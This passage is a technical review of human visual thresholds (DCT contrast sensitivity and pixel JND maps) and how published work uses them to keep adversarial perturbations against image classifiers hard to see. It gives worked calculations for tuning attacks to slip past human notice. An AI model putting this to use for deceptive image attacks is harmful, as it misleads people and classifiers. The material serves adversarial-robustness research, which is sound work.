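$$\theta(k_1,k_2)=\arcsin\frac{2k_1k_2}{k_1^2+k_2^2}$$

The angle is 0° for plain stripes, where one index is 0, and 90° when the two indices are equal. The model needs this term because a pattern that varies in both directions is the sum of two half-amplitude gratings slanting in opposite directions, and the eye does not add them completely. Ahumada, Watson and Peterson, who revised the model in 1993, combine them by adding fourth powers. When the gratings are at right angles, their joint effect is $(2\times 0.5^4)^{1/4}$, or about 0.6, of that of a single full-amplitude grating. Deng and Karam use 0.7 for this constant, $r$, so a pattern with equal indices needs 1/0.7, or 1.43, times the amplitude of plain stripes at the same frequency.

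### The luminance threshold

The model predicts the smallest visible change in luminance, $T$, in cd/m²:

$$\log_{10}T=\log_{10}\frac{T_{\min}}{r+(1-r)\cos^2\theta}+K\left(\log_{10}f-\log_{10}f_{\min}\right)^2$$

On logarithmic axes this is a parabola. Its lowest point, $T_{\min}$, is the threshold at the frequency people see best, $f_{\min}$, and $K$ sets how steeply the threshold rises on either side. Deng and Karam call $T$ a contrast sensitivity, but a large $T$ means the pattern is hard to see.

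All three quantities depend on the background luminance $L$:

$$T_{\min}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{L_T}{S_0}\left(\dfrac{L}{L_T}\right)^{\alpha_T} & L\le L_T\\[2mm] \dfrac{L}{S_0} & L>L_T\end{cases}$$

$$f_{\min}=f_0\left(\frac{L}{L_f}\right)^{\alpha_f},\qquad K=K_0\left(\frac{L}{L_K}\right)^{\alpha_K}$$

The last two formulas hold up to 300 cd/m². On brighter backgrounds, $f_{\min}$ stays at $f_0$ and $K$ at $K_0$. The constants are:

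| Quantity | Constants |
|---|---|
| Lowest threshold | $S_0=94.7$, $L_T=13.45$ cd/m², $\alpha_T=0.649$ |
| Most visible frequency | $f_0=6.78$ cycles per degree, $L_f=300$ cd/m², $\alpha_f=0.182$ |
| Steepness | $K_0=3.125$, $L_K=300$ cd/m², $\alpha_K=0.0706$ |
| Orientation | $r=0.7$ |

For a background of 87.8 cd/m², $T_{\min}$ is 87.8/94.7, or 0.928 cd/m². The most visible frequency is 5.42 cycles per degree, and $K$ is 2.87.

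### From luminance to a coefficient

Deng and Karam convert the luminance threshold into a threshold for the DCT coefficient with

$$t(k_1,k_2)=\frac{255\,T(k_1,k_2)}{2\,a(k_1)\,a(k_2)\,(L_{\max}-L_{\min})}$$

where $a(0)=\sqrt{1/8}$ and $a(k)=1/2$ for every other $k$, as in the transform itself. Multiplying $T$ by 255/175 turns cd/m² into grey levels, the steps of the 0 to 255 scale. Halving the result gives the pattern's amplitude, and dividing by $a(k_1)a(k_2)$ gives the coefficient that produces this amplitude.

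The 2 in the denominator is correct if $T$ is the distance between the pattern's brightest and darkest points, since the amplitude is half of that. But in 1993 Ahumada and colleagues defined their threshold as the distance from zero to the peak, which is already the amplitude. If the same definition applies to the 1992 constants, Deng and Karam's formula gives half the threshold that the model predicts. Anyone who reuses the formula should settle this first, because it changes every limit by a factor of two. The numbers below follow the formula as Deng and Karam give it.

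### Three patterns by hand

Pattern (0, 3) consists of plain stripes, so the orientation term has no effect. Its frequency, 6.19 cycles per degree, is 1.14 times the most visible frequency. The logarithm of 1.14 is 0.057, its square is 0.0033, and multiplying by $K$ gives 0.0094. The threshold is therefore $10^{0.0094}$, or 1.02, times the minimum, which is 0.948 cd/m². The amplitude is $255\times0.948/350$, or 0.69 grey levels. Dividing by $a(0)a(3)=0.177$ gives a coefficient of 3.91.

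The frequency of pattern (7, 7) is 3.76 times the most visible frequency. The same steps give a factor of 8.9, which the orientation term multiplies by 1.43. The threshold is 11.8 cd/m², which corresponds to an amplitude of 8.6 grey levels and a coefficient of 34.4.

The block mean, (0, 0), has a frequency of zero, where the logarithm in the threshold formula is undefined. Deng and Karam therefore give it the luminance threshold of (0, 1) or (1, 0), whichever is lower. With square pixels, both thresholds are 2.97 cd/m². This corresponds to an amplitude of 2.2 grey levels and a coefficient of 17.3, since the coefficient of a flat pattern is 8 times its amplitude.

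| | Block mean (0, 0) | (0, 3) | (7, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles per degree | 0 | 6.2 | 20.4 |
| Threshold in cd/m² | 2.97 | 0.95 | 11.8 |
| Amplitude in grey levels | 2.2 | 0.69 | 8.6 |
| DCT coefficient | 17.3 | 3.91 | 34.4 |

The amplitudes are those of the underlying cosines. Pixels sample each cosine at eight points, which can miss its peak, so the largest change to any pixel is slightly smaller than the amplitude, by about 2% for (0, 3) and 4% for (7, 7).

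### The published matrix

Deng and Karam publish their limits with the threshold multiplier λ set to 2, so each value is twice the calculated threshold. Rounded to one decimal place, the limits are:

| $k_1$ \ $k_2$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.6 | 24.5 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 9.5 | 12.8 | 17.8 | 25.2 |
| 1 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 13.4 | 18.7 |
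| 2 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 9.5 | 12.0 | 15.8 | 21.4 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 10.3 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 19.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 16.0 | 20.3 | 25.8 | 33.2 |
| 5 | 12.8 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 15.5 | 20.3 | 26.1 | 33.3 | 42.4 |
| 6 | 17.8 | 13.4 | 15.8 | 19.9 | 25.8 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 54.2 |
| 7 | 25.2 | 18.7 | 21.4 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 42.4 | 54.2 | 68.8 |

Doubling the three results above gives the published values of 34.61, 7.81 and 68.78, to within rounding. The last value is the most sensitive to rounding. A pixel width rounded to 0.0303 degrees gives 68.9, while the unrounded width of 0.03032 gives 68.8.

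The limits are lowest for patterns between the coarsest and the finest. Along the first row, they fall from 34.6 for the block mean to 7.8 for (0, 3), then rise to 25.2 for (0, 7). The smallest entry in the matrix is 6.3, for (1, 3) and (3, 1), but (0, 3) has the lowest threshold in grey levels. The rankings differ because a coefficient of 1 produces an amplitude of 0.25 grey levels in a pattern that varies in both directions but only 0.18 in plain stripes. Amplitudes are therefore better than coefficients for comparing visibility across patterns.

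### What a pixel limit allows

As a baseline for their own method, Deng and Karam ran an existing universal attack with a pixel limit of ε = 10. A change of 10 grey levels is about 14 times the threshold for the amplitude of the cosine pattern at (0, 3), 4.6 times the threshold for the block mean, and only 1.2 times the threshold for the pattern at (7, 7).

A perturbation can have a still larger coefficient without breaking the pixel limit. If it follows the signs of a cosine pattern and changes every pixel by exactly +10 or −10, its coefficient is nearly 19 times the threshold at (0, 3) and 1.9 times the threshold at (7, 7). Such a perturbation is plausible, since Deng and Karam found that the baseline attack's pixel changes clustered near the two ends of the permitted range.

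Lowering ε does not solve the problem. To keep the cosine at (0, 3) below its threshold, ε would have to be under 0.69. In an image that stores whole numbers, that limit would prevent any pixel from changing, even though the finest pattern could have an amplitude of 8.6 without crossing its own threshold.

In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) provide some evidence from real perturbations. They used ε = 16, the limit in a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences. They applied one DCT to the whole image of 299 by 299 pixels, rather than to separate blocks. The attack could use only the components whose two indices were both among the lowest $n$ of 299, with $n$ set to 256, 128, 64 or 32. At $n=128$ this leaves about 18% of the components.

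Sharma and colleagues could see the perturbations with $n$ of 128 or less, although the pictures remained recognisable. They describe perturbations under the same pixel limit but without a frequency restriction as imperceptible.

Comparing this result with the thresholds requires assuming a viewing condition. At 33 pixels per degree, the image is about 9 degrees wide. Component 128 completes 64 cycles across the image, or about 7 cycles per degree, while components 64 and 32 correspond to about 3.5 and 1.8 cycles per degree. The visible perturbations were therefore confined to coarse and middle frequencies, including those with the lowest thresholds in Deng and Karam's matrix.

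The result supports the model's distinction between frequencies better than its exact values. If an unrestricted perturbation changed each pixel by +16 or −16 at random, each DCT coefficient would typically change by 16. That is four times the calculated threshold for (0, 3), so the model predicts that people would see the change on a plain grey background. Sharma and colleagues saw nothing, possibly because texture in the photographs masked the change. They also judged visibility by looking at example images themselves, without testing other observers.

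### Thresholds for coarse patterns are too high

The parabola rises equally steeply towards low and high frequencies, but human thresholds rise less steeply towards low ones. At 1 cycle per degree, the formula gives a threshold 35 times the minimum. If a viewer enlarges the picture fourfold, pattern (0, 1) drops to about 0.5 cycles per degree, and its calculated threshold becomes roughly 900 cd/m². The display can produce only 175 cd/m², so the formula would allow any change to this pattern.

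Campbell and Robson's experiment with gratings provides a first check on the formula. Campbell's threshold at 1.4 cycles per degree was about 3 times his threshold at 4.2. The formula gives a larger ratio, 9 at Deng and Karam's luminance and about 21 at the higher luminance that Campbell and Robson used.

Watson, Solomon and colleagues (1994) made a more direct check in *DCT Basis Function Visibility* by measuring thresholds for the DCT patterns themselves. They showed a single 8 by 8 block on a uniform grey background of 40 cd/m² for about half a second. Observers chose which of two intervals contained the block, and the threshold was the contrast at which they were right 82% of the time.

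The next table gives each threshold amplitude as a multiple of the threshold for (0, 3). The measured values are estimates for one observer at 32 pixels per degree. The values in the middle column are for slightly smaller pixels and come from the revised model that Ahumada and colleagues published in 1993.

| Pattern | Deng and Karam's calculation | Revised model | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
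| (0, 1) | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (0, 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 7) | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.1 |

Deng and Karam's calculation is accurate for the fine pattern (0, 7) but not for the two coarse ones. It predicts that a change to the block mean is about three times harder to see than a change to (0, 3), but the observer found the change to the block mean easier to see. The measurements come from one person, but the gratings experiment also showed an error in the same direction.

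Ahumada and colleagues avoid the error by keeping the threshold at its minimum for all frequencies below the most visible one. They acknowledge that luminance sensitivity falls at low frequencies, but they want a picture that looks clean at one distance to stay clean when the viewer steps back. Otherwise, stepping back could shift a coarse change from frequencies where people miss it to frequencies where they see it. Ashraf and colleagues use the same parabola in castleCSF but correct it less drastically, with a low-frequency plateau.

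Flattening Deng and Karam's curve is a simple way to limit coarse changes. It alters only 8 of the 64 thresholds, and only four of them by more than 10%. The coefficient threshold for the block mean falls from 17.3 to 5.4, those for (0, 1) and (1, 0) fall from 12.2 to 3.8, and the one for (1, 1) falls from 6.2 to 3.9.

Watson and colleagues also refitted the constants to their measurements. The most visible frequency at high luminance, $f_0$, dropped from 6.78 to 3.68 cycles per degree. Lowering $K_0$ from 3.125 to 1.728 widened the parabola. At Deng and Karam's luminance, the lowest threshold would then lie at about 2.9 cycles per degree instead of 5.4, nearer the usual peak of the human CSF. The refitted model had a typical error of 2.94 decibels, or a factor of 1.4. They left the block mean out of this fit and discuss it separately.

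### One block or many

The thresholds also depend on how many blocks contain the pattern. For a single block with pattern (0, 3), Watson and colleagues' observer needed a contrast of about 2.5% to see it. Deng and Karam's threshold for the same pattern is nearly five times stricter and corresponds to a contrast of 0.54%.

To allow for patterns that repeat across a picture, as in a universal perturbation, Ahumada and colleagues divide the single-block threshold by the fourth root of the number of blocks that contribute to detection. They suggest 16 by 16 blocks, which gives a divisor of 4. Applied to the measured thresholds, this rule predicts the following contrasts for a pattern that extends across the picture:

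| Pattern | Deng and Karam's threshold | Measured threshold divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| (0, 1) | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| (0, 3) | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| (0, 7) | 1.7% | 2.0% |

With this allowance, Deng and Karam's thresholds are about right for the middle and fine patterns but still three to four times too high for the coarse ones. The agreement for the middle and fine patterns depends on the disputed factor of 2 in their conversion formula. Without it, all their thresholds would double, and even the limit for (0, 3) would be too high for a pattern that fills the picture.

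The Ahumada-Peterson formula accounts for the change in spatial frequency when a viewer moves back, but not for each block appearing smaller. When Watson and colleagues doubled the viewing distance, from 32 to 64 pixels per degree, they had to lower the model's peak sensitivity from 56 to 30. Entering a longer distance into the formula without this adjustment therefore makes the thresholds for single blocks too low.

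### Grey levels are not proportional to luminance

Deng and Karam's formulas treat luminance as proportional to pixel value, so a pixel value of 128 produces half the display's maximum luminance. Most displays instead roughly follow a power law with an exponent of about 2.2. If a display with a maximum of 175 cd/m² follows this law, a pixel value of 128 produces 38 cd/m², not the 88 cd/m² given by the formulas.

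Near mid-grey, raising the pixel value by 1 adds about 0.66 cd/m² on such a display, almost the same as the 0.69 cd/m² that Deng and Karam assume. But the background is less than half as bright, so the contrast more than doubles. Recalculating with the power law lowers the threshold for (0, 3) from 0.69 to 0.34 grey levels and the threshold for (7, 7) from 8.6 to 5.7. A perturbation at Deng and Karam's threshold for (0, 3) would therefore be at about twice the threshold for this display.

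To correct for this, one can measure the display's luminance at several pixel values and use the resulting curve to find the background luminance and the change in luminance from one grey level. The proportional formula is correct only if the display, or the file's encoding, is linear.

### Luminance thresholds do not fit colour channels

Deng and Karam extend the transform to colour images by adding channels, and they publish a single matrix of thresholds. But equal changes in red, green and blue are not equally visible. On Ahumada and colleagues' example monitor, full red contributes 13.3 cd/m² to white, full green 48.9 and full blue 4.7. Raising only a pixel's blue value by 1 adds one fourteenth as much luminance as raising all three values by 1.

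The revised model of 1993 has separate thresholds for luminance, a red-green channel and a blue channel, and it treats a change as visible if the change exceeds any of them. For coarse patterns, the red-green threshold is 0.36 times the luminance threshold and the blue threshold is 3 times the luminance threshold, each in the units of its own channel. Both colour thresholds start to rise at a quarter of the frequency where the luminance threshold starts to rise. Ahumada and colleagues note that real colour thresholds rise more steeply than the model's, but they chose the gentler slope because people differ in which colours look equally bright to them.

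From their monitor's values, one can calculate how much larger a change to one colour value can be than an equal change to all three:

| Value changed | Block mean | (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Red only | 3.4 times | 5 times |
| Green only | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Blue only | 5.6 times | 14 times |

A single matrix derived from luminance is about right when the red, green and blue values rise and fall together, but needlessly strict when only blue changes. When red rises and green falls, the two changes partly cancel in luminance but reinforce each other in the red-green channel, which a luminance threshold does not measure.

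Low-frequency colour changes are the most likely to be visible, because sensitivity to colour does not fall at low frequencies and the parabola's limits there are too high even for luminance. In Deng and Karam's example photograph, a perturbation confined to low frequencies appeared as colour artefacts on the ground.

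## Adjusting thresholds to brightness and texture

Deng and Karam calculate their thresholds for a plain mid-grey background. Clear sky is often close to this, so a threshold measured on a plain field is about right there. Grass already varies in brightness from one pixel to the next, which makes a small added change harder to see. This rise in the threshold, caused by image content at the same place, is called masking. A limit strict enough for the sky is therefore stricter than necessary for the grass.

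*A Survey of Visual Just Noticeable Difference Estimation* (Wu, Shi and Lin, 2019) illustrates masking with a faint bar of light that people can see on plain black but hardly notice on a striped pattern. The survey also shows one photograph with noise added in two ways, both with a root mean square error of about 11.6 grey levels. Evenly spread noise is easy to see, but the survey describes noise concentrated where a model predicts low sensitivity as almost invisible.

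A pixel-based JND map gives every pixel its own threshold in grey levels. *A perceptually tuned subband image coder based on the measure of just-noticeable-distortion* (Chou and Li, 1995) introduced an early and influential version for image compression. It adjusts each threshold for the average brightness around the pixel (luminance adaptation) and for how much the brightness varies there (texture masking).

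### Luminance adaptation

Write $B$ for the average pixel value in a small neighbourhood. The luminance threshold is

$$A(B)=\begin{cases}17\left(1-\sqrt{B/127}\right)+3 & B\le 127\\[1mm] \dfrac{3}{128}(B-127)+3 & B>127\end{cases}$$

The formula gives a threshold of 20 grey levels on black, 3 at mid-grey and 6 on white. In the bright half, the threshold is about 2.3% of the pixel value, so it follows Weber's law. In the dark half, the threshold rises as the background gets darker. Wu and colleagues describe a demonstration with a central patch on a black background. People could not see the patch when it was raised by 5 grey levels, could hardly see it at 15, and could mostly see it at 30. The formula's threshold of 20 lies between the last two values.

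Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, and Wu and colleagues both print the formula for dark pixels without the 3 added at the end. Without it, the threshold falls to 0 at a pixel value of 127 and jumps to 3 just above. At 120, the limit would be 0.5 grey levels instead of 3.5, so a pixel in a whole-number image couldn't change at all.

The constant probably belongs there. *Just Noticeable Distortion Model and Its Application in Image Processing* (Jia, 2005) includes it in both branches, and *GreedyFool* (2020), a paper on another adversarial attack, plots a curve with a minimum of 3 at a brightness of 127. Anyone implementing the formula should still check it against Chou and Li's original paper.

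The thresholds for dark pixels may also be too high. *BBAND Index* (2020) reports visible banding, the false contours that appear in smooth gradients, even in very dark areas. Its method for predicting banding therefore models brightness masking only for very bright pixels. Room light reflected from the screen also lowers the contrast of changes in shadows, so a change that is invisible in a bright office may be visible in a dark room.

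### Texture masking

To measure texture, Wu and colleagues use four filters, each covering 5 by 5 pixels. One takes a weighted average of the row above a pixel and subtracts the same average of the row below, and the others do this in other directions. The largest absolute value among the four results is the local contrast $G$. On a smooth patch, $G$ is near 0. If the pixels in the row above have the value 160 and those in the row below have the value 100, $G$ is 60. In the simplest models, the texture threshold is $0.115\,G$.

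This formula has trouble with edges. A roofline against the sky has high contrast, but noise beside a clean outline is easy to notice. Yang, Ling and colleagues (2005), in *Just noticeable distortion model and its applications in video coding*, therefore used an edge detector to find outlines and lower the thresholds there. Jia does this by dividing the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. A block with more than two edge pixels counts as an edge, and the spread of pixel values determines whether each remaining block is smooth or textured. For luminance, the texture threshold is then

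$$T=0.117\,G\,W$$

where $W$ is 1 for texture, 0.3 for edges and 0.1 for smooth areas, with gradual transitions between them. A local contrast of 60 gives a threshold of 7.0 grey levels in grass but only 2.1 at a roofline.

Even textures with the same contrast can differ in how well they hide a change. Wu and colleagues compare a regular pattern of slanted bars with random noise of lower contrast. The noise hides changes better, although a formula based on contrast predicts the opposite. They attribute this to people's ability to predict a regular pattern and notice departures from it. By this explanation, a brick wall should hide changes less well than a hedge. Their model predicts each pixel from its neighbours and measures how disorderly the prediction errors are within a window of 21 by 21 pixels.

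### Combining the two adjustments

Chou and Li take whichever threshold is larger. According to Wu and colleagues, this makes limits too high at edges and too low in textures. Yang and colleagues instead add the two thresholds and subtract part of their overlap:

$$J=A+T-C\min(A,T)$$

With $C=0$, the combined threshold is the sum of the two values, and with $C=1$ it is the larger of them, as in Chou and Li's rule. Wang and colleagues set $C$ to 0.3, following earlier work. Wu and colleagues give 0.25 in their account of the rule, while Jia uses 0.3 for luminance and smaller values for colour.

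Take a dark pixel in grass with a background of 32 and a local contrast of 60. The square root of 32/127 is 0.502, so the luminance threshold is $17\times0.498+3$, or 11.5. The texture threshold is 7.0, and the overlap is 30% of the smaller value, or 2.1. The combined threshold is $11.5+7.0-2.1$, or 16.4 grey levels. The same calculation for a middle and a bright pixel gives:

| | Dark pixel (32) | Middle pixel (127) | Bright pixel (223) |
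|---|---|---|---|
| Luminance threshold | 11.5 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Texture threshold in grass | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Overlap subtracted | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Combined threshold in grass | 16.4 | 9.1 | 10.7 |
| Threshold on a plain area | 11.5 | 3.0 | 5.3 |

A pixel limit of ε = 8 would be below the threshold at all three places in the grass. On plain areas, it would exceed the threshold at the bright pixel and be nearly three times the threshold at the middle pixel.

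Pixel maps do not distinguish between spatial frequencies, as Wu and colleagues also point out. The map allows a change of 3 grey levels on plain mid-grey whether the change is coarse or fine. But Deng and Karam's calculation gives a threshold amplitude of 0.69 for the stripes of pattern (0, 3). The map would therefore allow these stripes at an amplitude of 3, more than four times their threshold.

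### Adjusting DCT thresholds to the image

The thresholds for DCT coefficients can also take account of the image. Jia describes the method in DCTune, a model that Watson designed for image compression. If $t$ is a coefficient's threshold on mid-grey and $B$ is the block's mean pixel value, the model first adjusts for brightness and then for the block's own coefficient $c$:

$$t'=t\left(\frac{B}{128}\right)^{0.649},\qquad m=\max\left(t',\;|c|^{0.7}\,(t')^{0.3}\right)$$

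Deng and Karam's threshold for pattern (0, 3) is 3.91. In a mid-grey block of sky with a coefficient of 2 for that pattern, the threshold stays at 3.91. In a block of grass with a coefficient of 80, it rises to $80^{0.7}\times3.91^{0.3}$, or 32.3, about eight times as high. Only image content in the same pattern raises the threshold, so fine blades of grass do not raise it for coarse patterns.

The formula can still be wrong where a block contains both a roof and the sky. The edge between them produces large coefficients, which raise the limits for the whole block, including the plain sky. According to Wu and colleagues, these models also treat each block in isolation from its surroundings, which makes masking in complicated textures hard to estimate.

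The DCT and pixel formulas also differ in dark areas. For a background of 32, the DCT brightness adjustment multiplies the threshold by 0.41, while the pixel formula raises it from 3 to 11.5, nearly fourfold. Part of the difference may arise because the DCT formula uses pixel value as a stand-in for luminance, but the pixel formula also depends on the display and room in which people made the original judgements. Without measurements on the actual display, the lower of the two thresholds is safer in dark areas.

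### AdvJND uses only the map's shape

Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *AdvJND*, use a pixel map to redistribute an existing perturbation. They start with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the classifier's error. They calculate a JND map $J$, square it to exaggerate the differences between smooth and textured areas, and rescale it so that its largest value corresponds to the pixel limit:

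$$k=p\,\frac{J^2}{\max(J^2)}$$

Here $p$ is the original change of +ε or −ε, and $k$ is the new one. The method then divides $k$ by 4 wherever it is below ε/2. This presumably refers to the absolute value of $k$, because the rule as printed uses $k$ itself and would reduce every negative change.

Suppose ε is 8 and the highest threshold in the picture is 16.4. The pixel with that threshold changes by the full 8. A pixel with a threshold of 9.1 first gets a change of 2.5, which the final step reduces to 0.6. For a pixel with a threshold of 3, the final step reduces the change from 0.27 to 0.07. This step reduces the change at every pixel whose threshold is below 71% of the picture's highest.

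Because the method keeps only the relative values of the JND map, the perturbation can exceed every threshold in a plain picture. If the thresholds range from 3 to 3.5, the rescaled changes range from 5.9 to 8, about twice the predicted thresholds. None of these changes falls below ε/2, so the final step has no effect.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three image collections, with a different classifier for each. They applied it to FGSM and I-FGSM, which repeats FGSM in smaller steps. The table shows the percentage of images the classifiers still recognised when ε was 0.2 of the full range (51 grey levels). Lower values mean a more effective perturbation.

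| Perturbation | FashionMNIST | CIFAR10 | MiniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.33 | 83.4 | 97.82 |
| FGSM | 12.94 | 9.02 | 43.64 |
| FGSM with AdvJND | 29.48 | 9.22 | 58.49 |
| I-FGSM | 5.69 | 7.51 | 1.3 |
| I-FGSM with AdvJND | 16.57 | 7.52 | 2.44 |

AdvJND made almost no difference to effectiveness on CIFAR10 but lowered it by 11 to 17 percentage points on FashionMNIST. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to FashionMNIST's simple pictures of clothing, which have smooth backgrounds and little texture to hide a change.

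The evidence on visibility is weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared example pictures and enlarged patches by eye, and judged that I-FGSM at ε = 0.01 looked similar to their version at ε = 0.2. They also compared histograms of oriented gradients, which summarise an image's outlines and textures, and found that AdvJND preserved them better. They did not test whether observers could see the changes.

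### Limits set at a multiple of the JND

Wang and colleagues use the map's absolute values. Their pixel method takes ten steps and changes each pixel by at most $\alpha_0 J$ in total, where $\alpha_0$ serves as the threshold multiplier λ. They set $\alpha_0$ between 2.2 and 2.35 because informal trials suggested that occasionally exceeding the threshold did not spoil the picture. At 2.35, the middle pixel in the earlier example could change by up to 7 grey levels on a plain area and up to 21 in grass.

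The paper's printed texture formula needs correcting before use. It omits the factor of about 0.117 and multiplies local contrast by a smoothed edge map. Edge detectors normally output 1 at edges and 0 elsewhere, so using that map directly would keep high limits at edges and remove texture masking almost everywhere else. Protecting edges requires a map with low values at edges and high values elsewhere.

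A second method works on DCT coefficients in 8-by-8 blocks, with thresholds that depend on spatial frequency and local contrast. Wang and colleagues describe the JND as a limit on each coefficient, but their procedure multiplies the gradient by the JND and a constant $\beta_0$ at each step. As published, the procedure doesn't clip the result, so unlike the pixel method, it doesn't guarantee that the final change stays within a fixed multiple of the threshold.

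Wang and colleagues calculated perturbations for 1,000 ImageNet photographs on one classifier, Inception v3, and tested them on six others, three of which had been adversarially trained to resist such attacks. They compared their methods with FGSM and two iterative attacks: MIM, which accumulates gradients over successive steps, and DIM, which also varies the input image at random. These three attacks used a pixel limit of ε = 14. Each cell below shows the average success rate and then the average quality rating from 1 to 5.

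| Attack | Pixel limit | Pixel JND map | DCT thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.8%, 1.79 | 27.8%, 2.88 | 29.8%, 3.79 |
| MIM | 38.6%, 2.12 | 38.8%, 3.17 | 39.5%, 3.80 |
| DIM | 49.5%, 2.15 | 50.3%, 3.15 | 50.5%, 3.58 |

Wang and colleagues chose the multipliers to make the success rates similar, so the comparison shows how much quality improves at about the same average effectiveness. The effect on success rates still depended on the type of classifier. With DIM, the DCT method lowered the success rate from about 67% to 55% on the three ordinary classifiers and raised it from 32% to 46% on the three adversarially trained ones.

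Ten volunteers rated the quality of 50 randomly chosen altered images from each method, after seeing each one beside the original for two seconds. A rating of 3 meant acceptable distortion, 4 slight distortion, and 5 almost imperceptible distortion. The DCT method's averages of 3.58 to 3.80 are much better than the baseline's, but they are below the rating for slight distortion and do not support Wang and colleagues' description of the images as almost imperceptibly altered.

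The test also measured quality rather than detection. A volunteer could see a change and still rate the picture highly, and two seconds gave little time to find a faint one. The description mentions no pairs of identical images, which would have shown how people rate an unchanged picture.

Wang and colleagues also lowered the baseline's ε until its images matched theirs on FSIMc, a computed measure of image similarity. The pixel method then succeeded 1.9 to 4.5 percentage points more often than the baseline, and the DCT method 10.1 to 13.1 points more often. Both this study and AdvJND date from 2020 and used classifiers that are now old, so their success rates are mainly of historical interest.

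### Learned maps

Newer models learn thresholds from data instead of relying only on hand-written formulas. Zhao and colleagues cite models that add semantic cues (2024) and frequency information (2025). Semantic cues indicate what each part of a picture shows, so a map could set stricter limits on a face than on equally textured leaves. Frequency information addresses one of the main weaknesses of pixel maps.

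Learned maps depend on the distortions that people judged in the training data. Chen and colleagues list the main human datasets, most of which contain compression errors. KonJND-1k, for example, has 77,112 stimuli made from 1,008 pictures with two compression methods. An adversarial perturbation can look quite different from compression damage, so a map that predicts well on such a dataset may not work for perturbations. A dataset from 2023 covers 25 types of distortion but has only 106 reference pictures.

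Some learned systems also start from the older formulas. *JND-Guided Light-Weight Neural Pre-Filter for Perceptual Image Coding* (2025) describes a small network that simplifies images before compression. The network is trained on 2,008 image pairs produced with a traditional JND-guided filter. It may therefore learn the filter's mistakes too, although the training also aims to improve on the filter.

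Hand-built maps are still used elsewhere. *Dense Cross-Scale Image Alignment With Fully Spatial Correlation and Just Noticeable Difference* (2025) uses a map from a 2017 model to align overlapping pictures. Its alignment procedure counts only the amount by which the difference at each pixel exceeds that pixel's threshold. An attacker or tester could apply the same calculation to a perturbation to find where it exceeds the thresholds.

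### One map for three colour channels

Wang and colleagues calculate their pixel map from a grey version of the image and copy it to the red, green and blue channels. This gives blue the same limit as green, although an equal change to blue affects luminance much less. *Active Image Indexing* (2022), which describes how to make images easier for search systems to find, multiplies the map by a different weight for each channel: 0.24 for red, 0.12 for green and 0.63 for blue. A map value of 9.1 allows changes of 2.2, 1.1 and 5.7. A 2025 thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, hides watermarks using a map based on Chou and Li's work, which it also rescales by channel.

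Zhang and colleagues calculate a separate map for each channel, which creates a different problem. Suppose a patch of blue sky has red, green and blue values of 60, 130 and 220. The luminance formula treats the red value as a dark background and gives it a threshold of 8.3, but the patch has a grey value of about 119, for which the threshold is 3.5. The higher threshold has no basis in how people see the patch, because a low red value does not make the sky dark.

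Channel weights based on luminance still miss changes in tint, such as red rising while green falls. Jia instead converts the image into one luminance channel and two colour channels, each with its own constants for texture masking and overlap, which at least gives colour changes their own thresholds.

### One perturbation for many pictures

Masking varies from picture to picture, so it does little to help hide a universal perturbation in all of them. At each pixel, the perturbation must stay below the lowest threshold for that pixel in any picture.

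If 1% of photographs are plain mid-grey at a given pixel, a set of 1,000 independent photographs has a 99.996% chance of containing at least one of them. The shared limit at that pixel will then be about 3 grey levels. The same happens at most other pixels, so the map becomes nearly uniform and works much like an ordinary pixel limit.

One could multiply a universal pattern by each picture's JND map before adding it, much as the watermarking thesis adjusts its hidden signal. But the added change would differ from picture to picture, and its fooling rate would have to be measured again. Thresholds differ between spatial frequencies even on plain backgrounds, so Deng and Karam's single set of frequency thresholds, which leaves out texture masking, suits a universal perturbation better than a pixel map made for one photograph.

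## Limiting a perturbation by its thresholds

A calculated threshold becomes a limit when a program cuts every larger change down to size. Deng and Karam apply the DCT to each block of the perturbation and clip each coefficient $\Delta$ to its threshold $t$ times the threshold multiplier λ:

$$\Delta' = \max\bigl(-\lambda t,\ \min(\lambda t,\ \Delta)\bigr)$$

Clipping leaves a coefficient between $-\lambda t$ and $+\lambda t$ unchanged and moves one outside that range to the nearer end. The inverse transform then turns the clipped coefficients back into pixel changes.

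Suppose a perturbation raises a whole block by 6 grey levels and also adds the stripes of pattern (0, 3) and the finest pattern (7, 7), each with an amplitude of 5. With λ = 2, clipping has these effects:

| | Block mean (0, 0) | (0, 3) | (7, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient before clipping | 48 | 28.3 | 20 |
| Limit | 34.6 | 7.8 | 68.8 |
| Coefficient after clipping | 34.6 | 7.8 | 20 |
| Remaining change in grey levels | 4.3 | 1.4 | 5 |

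Clipping reduces the strength of the stripes by almost three quarters and leaves the finest pattern unchanged. Clipping one coefficient does not affect the others. Because the transform preserves the sum of squares, the result is also closer to the original perturbation than any other perturbation that satisfies all 64 limits.

### Checking the saved image

The altered picture must still be a valid image file, so its pixel values must be whole numbers between 0 and 255. Rounding typically changes each coefficient by about 0.29, well below the lowest threshold of 3.2. Clipping values to the allowed range can change coefficients much more in very dark or very bright areas. Anyone checking the limit should therefore subtract the original file from the saved one and transform the difference again.

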